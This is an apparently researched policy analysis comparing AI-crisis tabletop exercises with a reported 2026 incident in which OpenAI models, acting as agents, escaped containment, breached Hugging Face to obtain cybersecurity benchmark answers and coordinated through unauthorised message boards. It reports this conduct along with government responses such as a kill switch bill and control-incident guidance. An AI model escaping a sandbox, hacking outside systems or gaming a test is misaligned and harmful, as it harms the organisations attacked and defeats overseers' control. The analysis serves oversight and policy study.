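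OpenAI said in July that the models had been trying to obtain answers for a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard test of hacking skill (Virtualization Review, 2026, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*). In August the company published a technical report on how the models, acting as autonomous agents, had worked together. The report traced their behaviour back to May (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI*). OpenAI also revealed that unauthorised message boards had been central to the breach, and called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

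The table compares what players in earlier exercises had asked for with what the US government is publicly known to have had.

| What players had wanted | What the US government had in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast attribution | A public answer by 22 July, from the company responsible |
| Independent technical capacity | A centre for AI testing and standards at the Commerce Department, but critics said that companies relied on small private groups for outside tests |
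| A response plan | CISA's voluntary playbook, with no public account of its use |
| A way to shut systems down | No dedicated power over AI models, which a bill then proposed to create |

Attribution went much better than in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, but the government contributed little to it. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI said that Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI then identified its own models as the source. The White House was "monitoring" the incident on 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), but it isn't publicly clear when officials learned of it or from whom.

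A government cannot count on the responsible company to come forward. In Robot Insurgency nobody owned the agents, so nobody could have confessed. A company might also not notice what its models had done, or have reasons to keep quiet. The incident therefore did not test whether the government could have identified the attacker on its own, which was the players' worry.

Independent technical capacity was still in dispute months later. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports critics' complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic relied too heavily on small private organisations, such as the non-profit METR, to test models and respond to incidents. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged federal agencies to test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape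 sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their request suggests they did not think the government already did this well.

The response plan had a different weakness. In CISA's first exercise, players responded to a cyberattack involving an AI system, which an executive from Palo Alto Networks described as the compromise of a critical AI system. At Hugging Face, by contrast, AI agents carried out the attack. The playbook's advice on sharing information could still have been useful to both companies, and OpenAI had taken part in that exercise. But knowing whom to contact is only part of responding to an attack by an AI model.

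Three months after the break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed this difference in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits their operator set. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident an information system is the target, whereas in a control incident an AI system is the source. The same event can be both, as it was at Hugging Face.

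The document lists ten voluntary practices for companies, several of which resemble what players had asked for. The practices include being able to stop agents quickly, agreeing on how to score an incident's severity, notifying the government and running drills. European officials in the FlowGPT exercise had similarly wanted thresholds for deciding when AI incidents become a national crisis. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so a company still has to devise its own.

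The evidence suggests that this guidance did not come from exercises. Its introduction cites existing cybersecurity frameworks as its basis. It also followed a summer in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The agencies do recommend exercises, but that recommendation is standard in cybersecurity and does not show that an earlier AI exercise influenced the agencies.

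There is no public evidence that an exercise led to the shutdown bill, although Robot Insurgency players had wanted to shut down dangerous machines. Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced the bill on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that it would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. The breach that Hugging Face had just disclosed helped the sponsors make their case, but it did not give them the idea. Virtualization Review points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure.

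The overlap also does not show that the exercises' organisers foresaw the break-in. Attribution, expertise and a plan would help in almost any emergency, so players who ask for them will often seem to have been right. In RAND's scenario the agents killed people and took over factories, while the real agents, by OpenAI's account, were trying to get the answers to a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario came closer, with a laboratory that might have lost control, but it then moved on to China and AGI. Organisers could make a stronger claim to foresight if they published specific predictions beforehand, for example that a company rather than a government agency will identify the cause of the first serious incident.

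Even the real break-in did not produce agreement on what to do. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed new security standards for AI agents, as reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). By early December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).
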